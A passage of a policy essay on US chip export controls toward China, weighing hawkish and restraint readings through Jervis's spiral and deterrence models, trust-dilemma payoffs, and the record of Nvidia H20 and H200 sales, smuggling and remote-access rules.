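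Even so, China is only six to eight months behind in models despite being far behind in making chips. An advocate of restraint can conclude that chips matter less than hawks think, because Chinese engineers have learned to get more from the chips they have. A hawk can answer that copying and renting have hidden the shortage, and that it will show once the United States stops both. McGuire expected the shortage to get worse with the models of 2028 and 2029. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported in late November 2026 that Zhipu had delayed new models because it had lost access to advanced chips. That supports the hawks, but the American rule on data centres was only days old, and the delays do not yet show that Chinese models are getting weaker.

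The United States has already won back a lead in chips once. McGuire recalled that in 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the world's most powerful AI chip and had TSMC make it in Taiwan. After Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC, the company made no AI chips until 2024, when it produced one that was substantially worse. The United States recovered because China depended on a foreign factory and still lacked the machines to build a good substitute.

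A concession that leaves this dependence in place is easier to recover from than one that ends it. Chips that China has bought become outdated, but if China had advanced chipmaking machines, the United States could not cut off its supply of chips as it did with Huawei. The claim that a lost lead can't be won back is therefore strongest for sales of chipmaking machines, weaker for sales of chips, and weakest for a few months' delay in releasing models.

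### From a better model to a stronger military

A lead in models adds to military power only if armed forces can use the models. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) is a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that worries about Chinese AI. According to the report, Chinese models were 3 to 12 months behind American ones and good enough to help with intelligence analysis and planning operations, but China had not yet deployed them widely because they used too much energy and responded too slowly. An army that solved those problems with a year-old model might gain more than one that couldn't run the latest model in the field.

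Hacking is the main exception, because the model does the work itself and needs little equipment beyond a data centre. A few months' lead could let one country break into systems that the other did not yet know how to defend. But the defender can repair the flaws once it finds them. To make its advantage permanent, the attacker would have to do lasting damage, and it would risk retaliation from a nuclear power.

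### If superintelligence is not close

The case for strict controls depends on how soon AI might reach superintelligence, meaning systems that far surpass people at every mental task. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made this point in a January 2026 article with Tal Feldman, which considered whether progress would speed up towards superintelligence or level off for a long time. They argued that if it sped up, rivals could not quickly copy the technology, and the United States should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain as far as it could enforce them.

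The next month, the Brookings commentary *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) accepted that reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. A blockade might have given the United States a permanent advantage if superintelligence had been a few years away and only the best American chips could produce it. But building ever larger models no longer seemed to bring dramatic gains, and customers found the leading models hard to tell apart. Chinese companies had made good models despite the controls, including Zhipu's GLM-5, which relied entirely on Chinese chips. Under those conditions, it argued, strict controls mostly cost American companies their sales and leave the market to Chinese chips.

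Events since February have weakened the premise. Epoch's index kept rising at the same rate, so progress did not level off. Brookings used Zhipu to show that China could manage with its own chips, but if Reuters is right about Zhipu's delays, the company had come to need American ones. Still, steady progress doesn't mean that superintelligence is imminent, and the Brookings argument could still hold on the weaker premise that models will keep improving at a pace China can keep up with.

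Hawks have a better reply that doesn't depend on knowing when superintelligence will arrive. If the controls prove unnecessary, American companies will have lost some sales and China will have built its own chip industry somewhat sooner. If the United States loosens the controls and superintelligence then arrives, the country may have lost a lead it can't win back. A government that doesn't know which will happen should give more weight to the mistake it couldn't correct.

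This is a good argument, but it works only if superintelligence is close and the concession affects who gets there first. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence is close, and that in that case a sale of chips would raise China's chance of winning by ten percentage points. The sale would then add three percentage points to the risk of a permanent loss. A hawk could reasonably call that far too much risk to accept for Nvidia's revenue, although refusing the sale is also dangerous if it makes China race harder. Someone who thought the chips were too few or too late to matter would put the ten points close to zero, and could support the sale even while believing that superintelligence was close.

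## Checking whether refusal makes China race harder

Hawks want to refuse chips to China because they think a weaker China would be a safer rival. But refusal could frighten Chinese leaders into spending more on AI, taking less care over its dangers and rejecting any agreement to limit it. The restraint reading predicts this reaction, while the hawkish reading predicts that China will push ahead as fast as it can whatever Washington does. Political scientists have studied the same disagreement in older rivalries, and their work helps show what someone must believe about China to accept either prediction.

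### When firmness works and when it backfires

The political scientist Robert Jervis described both possibilities in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. The MIT OpenCourseWare course notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* restate them as two models of how wars start. In the deterrence model, a government makes a concession, hoping its rival will behave better. The rival concludes that threats work and makes new demands backed by new threats. When the government finally stands firm, the rival doesn't believe it and may push on into a war. In the spiral model, a government punishes its rival to improve its behaviour, but the rival, frightened or angry, behaves worse. The government decides the punishment was too mild and adds more, and even two countries with only minor differences can end up at war.

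The appeasement objection applies the deterrence model to China, while advocates of restraint apply the spiral model. According to the course notes, spirals start partly because people believe circumstances forced them to act aggressively. They assume the other side knows this, so they take its hostile reaction for malice. According to other lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a concession can also start a spiral if the rival comes to despise the state that conceded and tries to bully it.

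The notes suggest four questions for choosing between the models. Is the rival an aggressor, and does it know it is? Are its demands legitimate, at least in its own eyes? Is it strong enough to think that its threats produced the concession? Would the concession help it to take more later? The answers to the last two favour standing firm on chips, because China is strong and computing power accumulates. The first two are harder to answer. Chinese leaders regard Taiwan as part of China, and according to the notes, standing firm may be more dangerous against a state that believes in its claims, even if they are bad.

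Jervis did not think fear explains every long rivalry. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls being surprised by an article in which Jervis argued that the security dilemma had not caused the Cold War. When they met, Gavin asked him, "If the Cold War is not a security dilemma, then what is?" Governments with incompatible aims will also frighten each other, so evidence that China is afraid would not show that fear is the source of the dispute.

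### Whether AI favours attack

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked "why are we not all dead?" if states threaten each other so easily. He answered that the security dilemma is much worse at some times than at others, depending mainly on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

Suppose a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attack with 60 cents of defence. If the rival spends an extra $100 million, the state answers with $60 million, the rival replies with $36 million, and the increases soon become negligible. If offsetting each dollar takes $1.20, the replies keep growing, first to $120 million and then to $144 million. Jervis also asked whether states do better to strike first or to wait with the weapons they already have. In 1914 most European leaders thought that attacking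 first had the advantage. Trench warfare and machine guns showed that they were wrong, but by then they had already hurried into war because of that belief.

Scholars disagree about whether AI will favour attackers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung 2026) lists fears that it will help them invent biological weapons, find and destroy submarines, or build an impenetrable missile defence. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), James Fearon argues that a nuclear power could defeat such schemes with decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons, and that no attacker could test a disarming strike under real conditions. Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of such a strike could provoke a war even if the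 strike were impossible.

Defence is even harder to tell from offence in AI. A fort can't be used to invade, so building one should not frighten the neighbours much, but AI's civilian and military uses are often identical. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same volume, say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because inspectors would have to look into each country's military and economic secrets. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) agree about AI in general but think a project to build superintelligence would stand out, because it would need the largest data centres and no country's economy would depend on it yet. They admit this could change if developers learned to train such systems at many separate sites or with much less computing power.

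A hospital and an air force can use the same chips, so Chinese leaders can't tell from American export controls alone whether the United States wants to protect itself or to keep China behind. Jervis gives Britain's navy before the First World War as an example of this problem. Britain needed the navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships threatened Germany's colonies and trade. The Germans were well aware of this threat, which the British often overlooked.

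If Katzke and Futerman are right, a mutual limit on the largest training projects should calm both countries' fears better than any decision about chips, because each could see what the other had given up. But states may find it hard to reassure each other even when they are fairly safe. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, points out that when defence has the advantage, all states have reason to buy defensive weapons, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to show that it is peaceful. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons still protect both countries, the two are in less danger than they fear, but neither can easily prove its good intentions with a small gesture.

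### A state can be greedy and afraid

Jervis's two models suit a rival that is mainly ambitious or mainly frightened. Charles Glaser, who developed the models further in the 1990s, pointed out that a greedy state may also have good reason to worry about its safety. Threats that deter such a state also make it more afraid, while concessions that reassure it may let it take more.

If China is like this, refusing to sell it chips could both weaken it and make it more hostile. A government that took Glaser's point seriously would try to deny China the means to dominate others while convincing it that nobody meant to attack it. It might refuse to sell advanced chips while offering limits on AI that would also bind the United States. How much reassurance it should offer would depend on how far fear drives China, and the two readings still differ on that.

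### The trust dilemma in numbers

Jervis compared frightened states to the hunters in a story by Rousseau. If they all stay at their posts, they catch a stag, but if one chases a rabbit, the others get nothing. They all prefer stag to rabbit, but a hunter who doubts his companions will chase a rabbit too. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

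They argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. The race could start a war before anyone had won, produce a system nobody could control, or give whoever did control it enough power to end democracy at home. Both countries should therefore prefer that neither builds such a system, and each should build one only if it expects the other to.

An example with invented numbers shows how much trust restraint requires. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing against a restrained rival at 3, a race by both at 2, and holding back while the rival races at 0. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. On average, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be more than two-thirds.

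For a government that would rather dominate its rival than share restraint with it, the 3 becomes a 5. That government does better by racing, however trustworthy its rival is: it gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. China's payoff for racing while its rival holds back is 5 on the hawkish reading and 3, or at any rate less than 4, on the restraint reading.

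The example also shows how a refusal could make a security-seeking China race. If Chinese leaders thought there was a 70 per cent chance that the United States would hold back, they would hold back too. If new chip controls lowered their estimate to 60 per cent, they would race, although their aims had not changed. A government that valued dominance at 5 would already be racing, so the controls would not change its choice.

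Changing the other numbers changes how much trust restraint requires.

| What the government believes | Both hold back | It races, rival holds back | Both race | It holds back, rival races | Restraint pays if the chance that the rival holds back is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The starting example | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| A race would be more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| It could live with falling behind | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
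| Falling behind would be a catastrophe | 4 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 86% |
| Dominance is nearly as good as mutual restraint | 4 | 3.8 | 2 | 0 | 91% |
| Dominance is best of all | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Never |

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the four outcomes with values of 10, 2, 1 and 0. With those numbers, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival will hold back is more than one in nine, so an agreement could survive even if inspectors missed a good deal. The threshold is low because they think a race would be disastrous compared with mutual restraint. Miles Brundage would probably agree, since he thinks competition already makes AI companies cut corners on safety. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, would give a race a higher value because she thinks a fast and open race might be safer than a long period in which neither country knows what the other can do.

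Jervis thought that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent because, as an island, it could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, while Austria had strong neighbours and could not wait. In AI, the United States has far more chips than China and its models are some months ahead, so it can more safely hold back first and see what China does. China has less room for error, so the same threat should alarm it more.

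Katzke and Futerman assume that states care most about their own survival, which keeps the value of dominance below 4. They take this assumption from Americans who want to race because they think the United States needs superintelligence to protect itself, and they apply it to China too. This is a fair answer to someone who wants to race only for safety, but it doesn't answer hawks who think China wants dominance for its own sake.

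Even if Chinese leaders do value dominance at 5, the reason may not be greed. According to Jervis, France went on the offensive in 1799 because its leaders believed that only quick victories would make their existing territory safe. Their motive was fear, but that made no difference to France's neighbours. Chinese leaders who thought that the United States would break any agreement might also see dominance as their only real protection. An American concession could change the minds of such leaders, but not of leaders who wanted to rule over others.

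We can use the same numbers to work out how dangerous AI would have to seem before an ambitious state held back. Suppose that dominance is worth 5 if China controls its superintelligence, and nothing if the system escapes control. Chinese leaders would then prefer mutual restraint to racing against a restrained America if they thought the chance of escape was above 20 per cent. At 40 per cent, racing would be worth only 3, and China would be back in the trust dilemma. So what Chinese leaders believe about the danger of AI matters as much as what they want from the United States.

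Jervis adds that a prisoner's dilemma looks more like a stag hunt if the players expect to meet repeatedly. In the example, a player who cheats gets 5 in the first year and 2 from the race that follows in the second, for a total of 7, while two years of mutual restraint are worth 8. But a player who can win permanently by cheating in the first year has no reason to worry about the second. So a hawk who thinks self-improving AI will soon decide the contest has ruled out one of the main ways to restrain an ambitious China.

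### Whether China is racing

China's behaviour is better evidence than assumptions about its motives. Rendall and his co-authors conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They don't see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they think China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to reach superintelligence before the United States. They quote the AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

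One of his co-authors traces how this story spread in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. People in American technology and defence took notice when China published its national AI plan in 2017. The next year Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a $249 million Defense Department deal, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America had to win "the AI War".

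This history shows that many Americans profited from the story of a race, which is a good reason to check it carefully. But the story could still be true. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim in that passage is about who promotes it, so we need separate evidence of what the Chinese government is doing.

That evidence is hard to interpret. Katzke and Futerman think that nobody could keep a superintelligence project secret for long, because other countries could monitor its energy use, buildings and supplies. If they are right, the lack of a visible Chinese project counts against the hawks. But if China wanted to race and couldn't get enough chips, it might look much the same as if it weren't interested. By keeping chips from China, the United States has made it harder to learn whether China wants to race.

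The effect on chipmaking is clearer. The Center for Strategic and International Studies found that American and allied controls have accelerated China's effort to make its own chips. Refusal has therefore made China work harder at one part of AI, but there is no good evidence that it has started a Chinese race to superintelligence.

Even if refusal makes China work harder on advanced AI, China may not get there sooner. If export controls halved the computing power available to Chinese companies, and the government responded by raising what was left by half, the companies would still have only three-quarters of the original amount. Hawks can accept that pressure makes China try harder and still favour pressure, so long as losing the chips slows China more than the extra effort speeds it up. The balance could change over several years as new Chinese chip factories open.

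Rendall and his co-authors also warn that a race would take time and money away from safety research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it. They think China may feel compelled to race if the American story becomes widely accepted. Even if China were two years behind, it could build a system that escaped its control if it had stopped caring about safety. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival will keep up if it can steal American research, and may attack the data centres before the Americans finish if it can't. Guarding the research tightly could therefore be more dangerous than letting it leak, though any government would hesitate to attack a nuclear power.

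### Plans older than the controls

China's subsidies for its chipmakers, its 2017 plan to lead in AI and its interest in military AI all came years before the American controls. In the plan, the Chinese government called for closer cooperation between the armed forces and civilian industry, and in a 2019 defence white paper it said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon.

Fear may have played some part all the same. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from supplying processors for an upgrade to China's fastest supercomputer, so Chinese officials already knew when they wrote the 2017 plan that Washington might cut off their supply of chips. The United States was also preparing to use AI in war. According to Transformer, the Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. A government that makes military plans for AI takes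 it seriously, but it could be planning for defence or for conquest.

The early plans make it implausible that China would stop trying to catch up if the United States lifted its controls. In a better version of the restraint reading, China would keep trying to catch up but would be less hostile and more willing to accept limits.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China's aims are revisionist. In their view, the United States and China want incompatible world orders, and China is pursuing its own by investing in military and technological power and planning an invasion of Taiwan. They expect China to support international limits on AI because it intends to cheat, while American courts would make American companies comply. They also think China is behind and would gain by slowing everyone else down. They cite Germany's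 violations of the Versailles treaty and the Soviet Union's record on arms control as precedents.

Critics of accommodation say that China plans to cheat when it supports limits on AI, but if China rejected limits, they could say that it was racing for dominance. Their argument about cheating is therefore a poor test of Chinese motives. Their other argument is stronger. Any country that is behind gains if the leader has to slow down, so Chinese support for limits is weak evidence of peaceful aims. But that support doesn't show ambition either, because a frightened country would want to slow its rival just as much as an ambitious one would.

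Taiwan is the best evidence that China is revisionist, since a government ready to take the island by force wants to change the present order at least that far. But its ambitions might end there, much as the United States was content with being the dominant power in the Americas after 1900. China could want Taiwan without preferring dominance in AI to a limit that bound both it and the United States. The two aims overlap, though, because Taiwan's factories produce many of the world's advanced chips, so a war over the island would also be fought over computing power.

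### What Beijing's words can prove

Chinese officials often describe American policy as a bid for dominance. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the commerce ministry called Amodei's essay on pacing AI "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The ministry treated one executive's essay as American policy, although Trump had attacked the idea of a slowdown.

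The Global Times quoted three Chinese researchers, also critical. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei accepted the need for eventual cooperation with China while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

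The spiral model predicts these reactions. Amodei justified the slowdown by citing the danger of AI, and the ministry saw it as a plan to hold China back. But a government that wanted dominance would also have reason to denounce controls that stood in its way. Xiang's complaint is accurate, since Amodei does want both cooperation and a larger lead, but it doesn't show what the Chinese government wants.

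What a government says can still be evidence of its intentions. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) presents a model in which a state that feels threatened can arm, change its alliances or attack first. In this model, even "cheap talk", meaning statements that require no sacrifice to make, can change what other states believe about the speaker's intentions. One reason is that hostile words may provoke an unwanted reaction, so a government has some reason not to use them lightly. Friendly words carry less risk, so a government with almost any aims might use them.

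Chinese assurances of peaceful intent therefore prove very little, while an open statement that China meant to dominate others would be much stronger evidence. Li Keqiang's reported remark to Trump about dominating all technologies comes fairly close to such a statement, though it concerned industry and exports. China's 2025 AI action plan calls for international cooperation, which is evidence of the position China wants to take in public but is not enough to show that it would accept inspectors.

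Official statements can also affect policy even if the people who first made them were insincere. Chinese officials who hear for years that export controls are part of an American plan for hegemony will probably prepare for a hostile United States. They may then put the chance of American restraint below the two-thirds in the example and advise their leaders to race.

American statements can have the same effect in China. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority", and wrote of an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman point out that such language gives Chinese leaders good reason to worry about their security. An American who dismisses China's peaceful statements as empty talk can hardly expect Chinese leaders to trust an American promise that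 this superiority would never threaten them.

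## Trying the tests on the sale of Nvidia chips

Chinese officials' statements are weak evidence of what China wants, but their actions when the United States offered them better chips should be stronger evidence. The United States did this twice, with the H20 in July 2025 and the H200 that December, and Americans on each side of the debate had predicted what would follow.

### What each side expected

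Hawks expected China to buy all it could. Pottinger told Congress that the H200 decision would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Phillips-Robins (2025) reported in *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that Doshi called the decision "possibly decisive in the AI race" and that Sullivan said China's leaders "can't believe their luck". The Institute for Progress estimated that without limits China would probably buy more than two million chips within a year. That would cut the American advantage in installed computing power from more than ten times to between 1.2 and 5 times.

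Phillips-Robins, then at the Carnegie Endowment, thought China might get chips slowly and in small numbers, as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had. Trump had promised those two countries millions of chips in May 2025, but the first approvals took six months and covered only 35,000.

The administration and Nvidia expected sales to keep China dependent. Saari (2025) sets out the reasoning in *The Rise and Fall of Nvidia's Geopolitical Strategy*. A Chinese company will stay with Nvidia as long as switching would hurt it more than the risk of relying on an American supplier. Switching would hurt because Chinese chips are worse and engineers would have to rewrite software made for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. If Nvidia sells good chips in China, companies still have these reasons to stay, and Huawei loses the customers it needs to improve. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales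 to China Right and Wrong*, from ITIF, a think tank that favoured the sales, added that Nvidia could spend the revenue on designing its next chips.

Hawks doubted that refusing to sell China chips would help Huawei much. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) argued in July that Chinese chipmakers could not produce on Nvidia's scale, so demand for the H20 would not simply move to them.

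The restraint reading implies a third prediction. If China races because it fears being cut off, an offer to sell it chips should ease that fear, and Chinese officials should become less hostile and in less of a hurry to replace American chips.

### China turns down the H20

Nvidia's H20 has little raw computing power, which makes it poor for training large models, but plenty of memory, which makes it good for running them. American officials disagreed about why they had allowed its sale to China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, suggested that the sale was a concession in return for rare-earth magnets, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. Bessent had earlier told the Senate that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths".

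By the time Nvidia got its licences in August, the arrangement was in trouble. Members of Congress had introduced bills in May that would require exporters to fit chips with location tracking, and possibly a remote off switch. The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia in July over alleged back doors in the H20, which Nvidia denied. That month Lutnick also said on television that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip, to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Saari writes that Chinese officials found this insulting, partly because it recalled the Opium Wars. On 17 September the Cyberspace Administration banned Chinese companies from buying the H20.

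The threats and insults made buying American chips seem riskier to Chinese leaders, and the chip on offer had only a modest advantage. Those who argued for keeping China dependent also overlooked that the Chinese government would decide whether to buy. It has to consider what a cut-off would do to every Chinese company at once, so it can have good reason to refuse chips that a company like Alibaba, considering its own business, has good reason to want.

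Less than three months after China refused the H20, Trump offered the much better H200. There is no good evidence that the refusal caused the offer, though a hawk could say it did. When China held back from the H200 as well, Washington did not offer Blackwell chips. Rhodium Group had warned of a related problem in July 2025. It said that if Washington permits better exports whenever Chinese chips improve, Beijing gains another reason to support its own chipmakers, since their progress also brings it better American chips.

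### The terms for the H200

The January 2026 rule covered chips below set limits on memory bandwidth and total processing performance. The performance limit was a score of 21,000, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Besides meeting the testing requirement and the cap of half its American shipments, an exporter had to certify to the Bureau of Industry and Security that the sales would not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. The exporter also had to certify that the buyer would screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

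The government collected its 25 per cent as an import duty. The rule eased only exports from the United States, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out, and officials would still normally refuse to let a company ship the same chips from abroad. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring the chips to the United States, where they incurred the duty, before sending them to China. ITIF objected that Washington should not impose fees on its own chipmakers while China was spending tens of billions of dollars more to support its chip industry.

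These terms protected American customers and were meant to keep the chips away from the Chinese military. They required nothing of the Chinese government, which could accept any number of chips up to the cap, including none.

### Beijing restricts the H200

Chinese customs officials told agents in January that the H200 was "not permitted" to enter the country, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*. By mid-month Sacks, who had defended the sales, was saying that China was rejecting the chip and outfoxing American strategy (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

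The Chinese government then made exceptions. Wang and Delach report in *Acceleration or Autonomy?* that it authorised 400,000 chips for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and considered making companies buy a quota of Chinese chips with every H200 order. The three companies had not yet placed firm orders. The US State Department also caused delays by holding up licences in February to press for a security review and tighter conditions.

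On 24 February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Lutnick testified in April that none had gone there. In May Semafor reported that China had banned imports of "some Nvidia chips", possibly including the H200. The first H200 deliveries came soon afterwards. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, described exports so far as "minimal", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then his department had cleared more than ten Chinese firms to buy the chips.

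### How many chips arrived

Later reports seem to contradict Kessler. In November, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Much of the confusion arises because the figures count different things.

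| Figure | Date | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 chips | Early 2026 | Purchases that Beijing authorised for three companies | Wang and Delach |
| "Very few" | 14 July 2026 | Chips shipped under American licences | The Standard |
| Fewer than 200,000 chips | July 2026 | The total that Beijing might approve | CNA |
| $2.4 billion | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Nvidia's licensed sales to China of the whole Hopper family, which includes the H200 | AsiaOne |
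| About 600,000 chips | November 2026 | H200s in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission | CNA |
| About 10,000 chips each | November 2026 | H200s that several large internet companies had received | CNA |

The figure of 600,000 chips still conflicts with the $2.4 billion in sales, since together they imply a price of $4,000 a chip. In late October dealers in China were asking about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year before. Even the earlier price was about $37,500 a chip, including a share of the server. Nvidia can't have sold the chips before the summer, because Kessler's "very few" covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to South China Morning Post's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain trivial despite approvals*. Perhaps Nvidia shipped many chips without yet recording a sale, or perhaps the two unnamed people who supplied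 the figure of 600,000 exaggerated. Either way, those chips had not reached the mainland.

Nvidia's revenue can be used to estimate roughly how many chips had reached mainland China. Nvidia has not published its price, but at $20,000 to $37,500 each, $2.4 billion would have paid for 64,000 to 120,000 chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that the sum also covers other Hopper products, so the number of H200s may be lower. If "several" companies means at least three, they had received at least 30,000 between them. So between 30,000 and 120,000 licensed chips had probably reached mainland China by November. The lower half of that range is likelier, because some of the chips Nvidia sold may be among those in Hong Kong.

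### What the cap would have allowed

China could have bought far more. The cap was half the number of H200s Nvidia has shipped to American customers, so estimating it requires a guess at that number. If Nvidia shipped two million, China could have bought one million.

The American government puts Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips, while Rhodium Group cites other estimates of 700,000 or more. Phillips-Robins puts the H200 about 30 per cent ahead of Huawei's best chip of the time, the Ascend 910C. If all Huawei's chips were 910Cs, its output was equivalent to about 154,000 H200s on the low estimate and 538,000 or more on the high ones.

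| H200s shipped to American customers | Most that China could buy | Multiple of Huawei's 2025 output, low estimate | Multiple of Huawei's 2025 output, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 500,000 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 million | 1 million | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 million | 1.5 million | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| What probably arrived | 30,000 to 120,000 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.06 to 0.2 |

The first three rows assume that Washington would have licensed every chip the cap allowed, that Beijing would have let them all in, and that the buyers had enough electricity to run them. They also assume that the chips would have added to China's supply, but Phillips-Robins expected many to replace chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have smuggled or rented, at least if sales stayed in the low hundreds of thousands. If a quarter of a million had replaced others in this way, the multiples in the second row would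 fall to 4.9 and 1.4. Huawei has presumably made more chips in 2026 than in 2025, which would lower the multiples further. On the other hand, the cap applied to each model separately, so AMD's equivalent chip, the MI325X, had its own allowance.

Even with these doubts, the hawks were right that the rule allowed a very large transfer. The 600,000 chips reported in Hong Kong would equal one to four years of Huawei's production at its 2025 rate. The Chinese government did more than the American cap to keep them out.

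### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies had other sources of chips besides licensed H200s. Dealers were offering servers with banned Blackwell chips for more than 20 million yuan each, so some of these chips were evidently reaching China. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, complained in July that Commerce Department guidance seemed to let Chinese companies keep Blackwells they had obtained by smuggling or through loopholes. Chinese companies also had legal substitutes. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker than the H200 but comply with the export rules. At list price, the cards came to over $35 billion, more than 14 times what Nvidia earned from its licensed Hopper sales that quarter.

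Chinese companies began renting chips abroad because of a gap in American rules, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. From October 2023 nobody could export advanced chips to a third country if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The rule did not say whether that included a company that only rented time on the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security had once advised that its controls did not cover computing services because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of advanced chips.

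The rule of November 2026 requires a licence when a data centre anywhere gives companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That equals about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The 10,000 H200s that one Chinese internet company obtained under licence provide about 13 times as much. The rule counts linked data centres as one to stop operators from splitting customers among small sites, and it also applies if an operator finds Chinese customers after the chips arrive, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters need licences for most advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the customer is an American company.

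The rule's effect will not be clear before mid-February 2027, when a 90-day deadline expires for data centres already serving Chinese customers. It may also face a legal challenge. The bureau now claims that such renting has been illegal since 2023, but WilmerHale notes that the bureau had backed a bill to give it that authority.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue in a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expected other customers to take the chips. Some of the forecast loss may have nothing to do with Chinese customers, because the rule also restricts sales to non-Chinese companies in the five countries. Still, the size of the forecast suggests that rented chips gave China much more computing power than the H200 sales did. Washington had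 tolerated these rentals for three years, yet far fewer critics called them a gift to Beijing.

### How the Huang affair changed policy

Bessent had pressed for such a rule for months, against Lutnick and other advisers who feared upsetting China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*. He got it within days of Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia. Huang had admitted to an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. She had worked for a Singaporean firm that American authorities accuse of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China. Nobody has proved either allegation. Trump said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law and did not consider him a security risk (Orton 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Nvidia's board brought Huang back on 23 November, while an independent investigation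 continued.

GZERO Media describes the rule as an attempt to calm the public outcry without provoking China too much. Bessent had wanted the rule long before the scandal, so the outcry probably affected its timing more than its content. The outcry may also explain why Nvidia told investors on 17 November that it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China. The company gave no reason. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thought it wanted to reassure regulators, but with so many chips stuck in Hong Kong there was little point in sending more.

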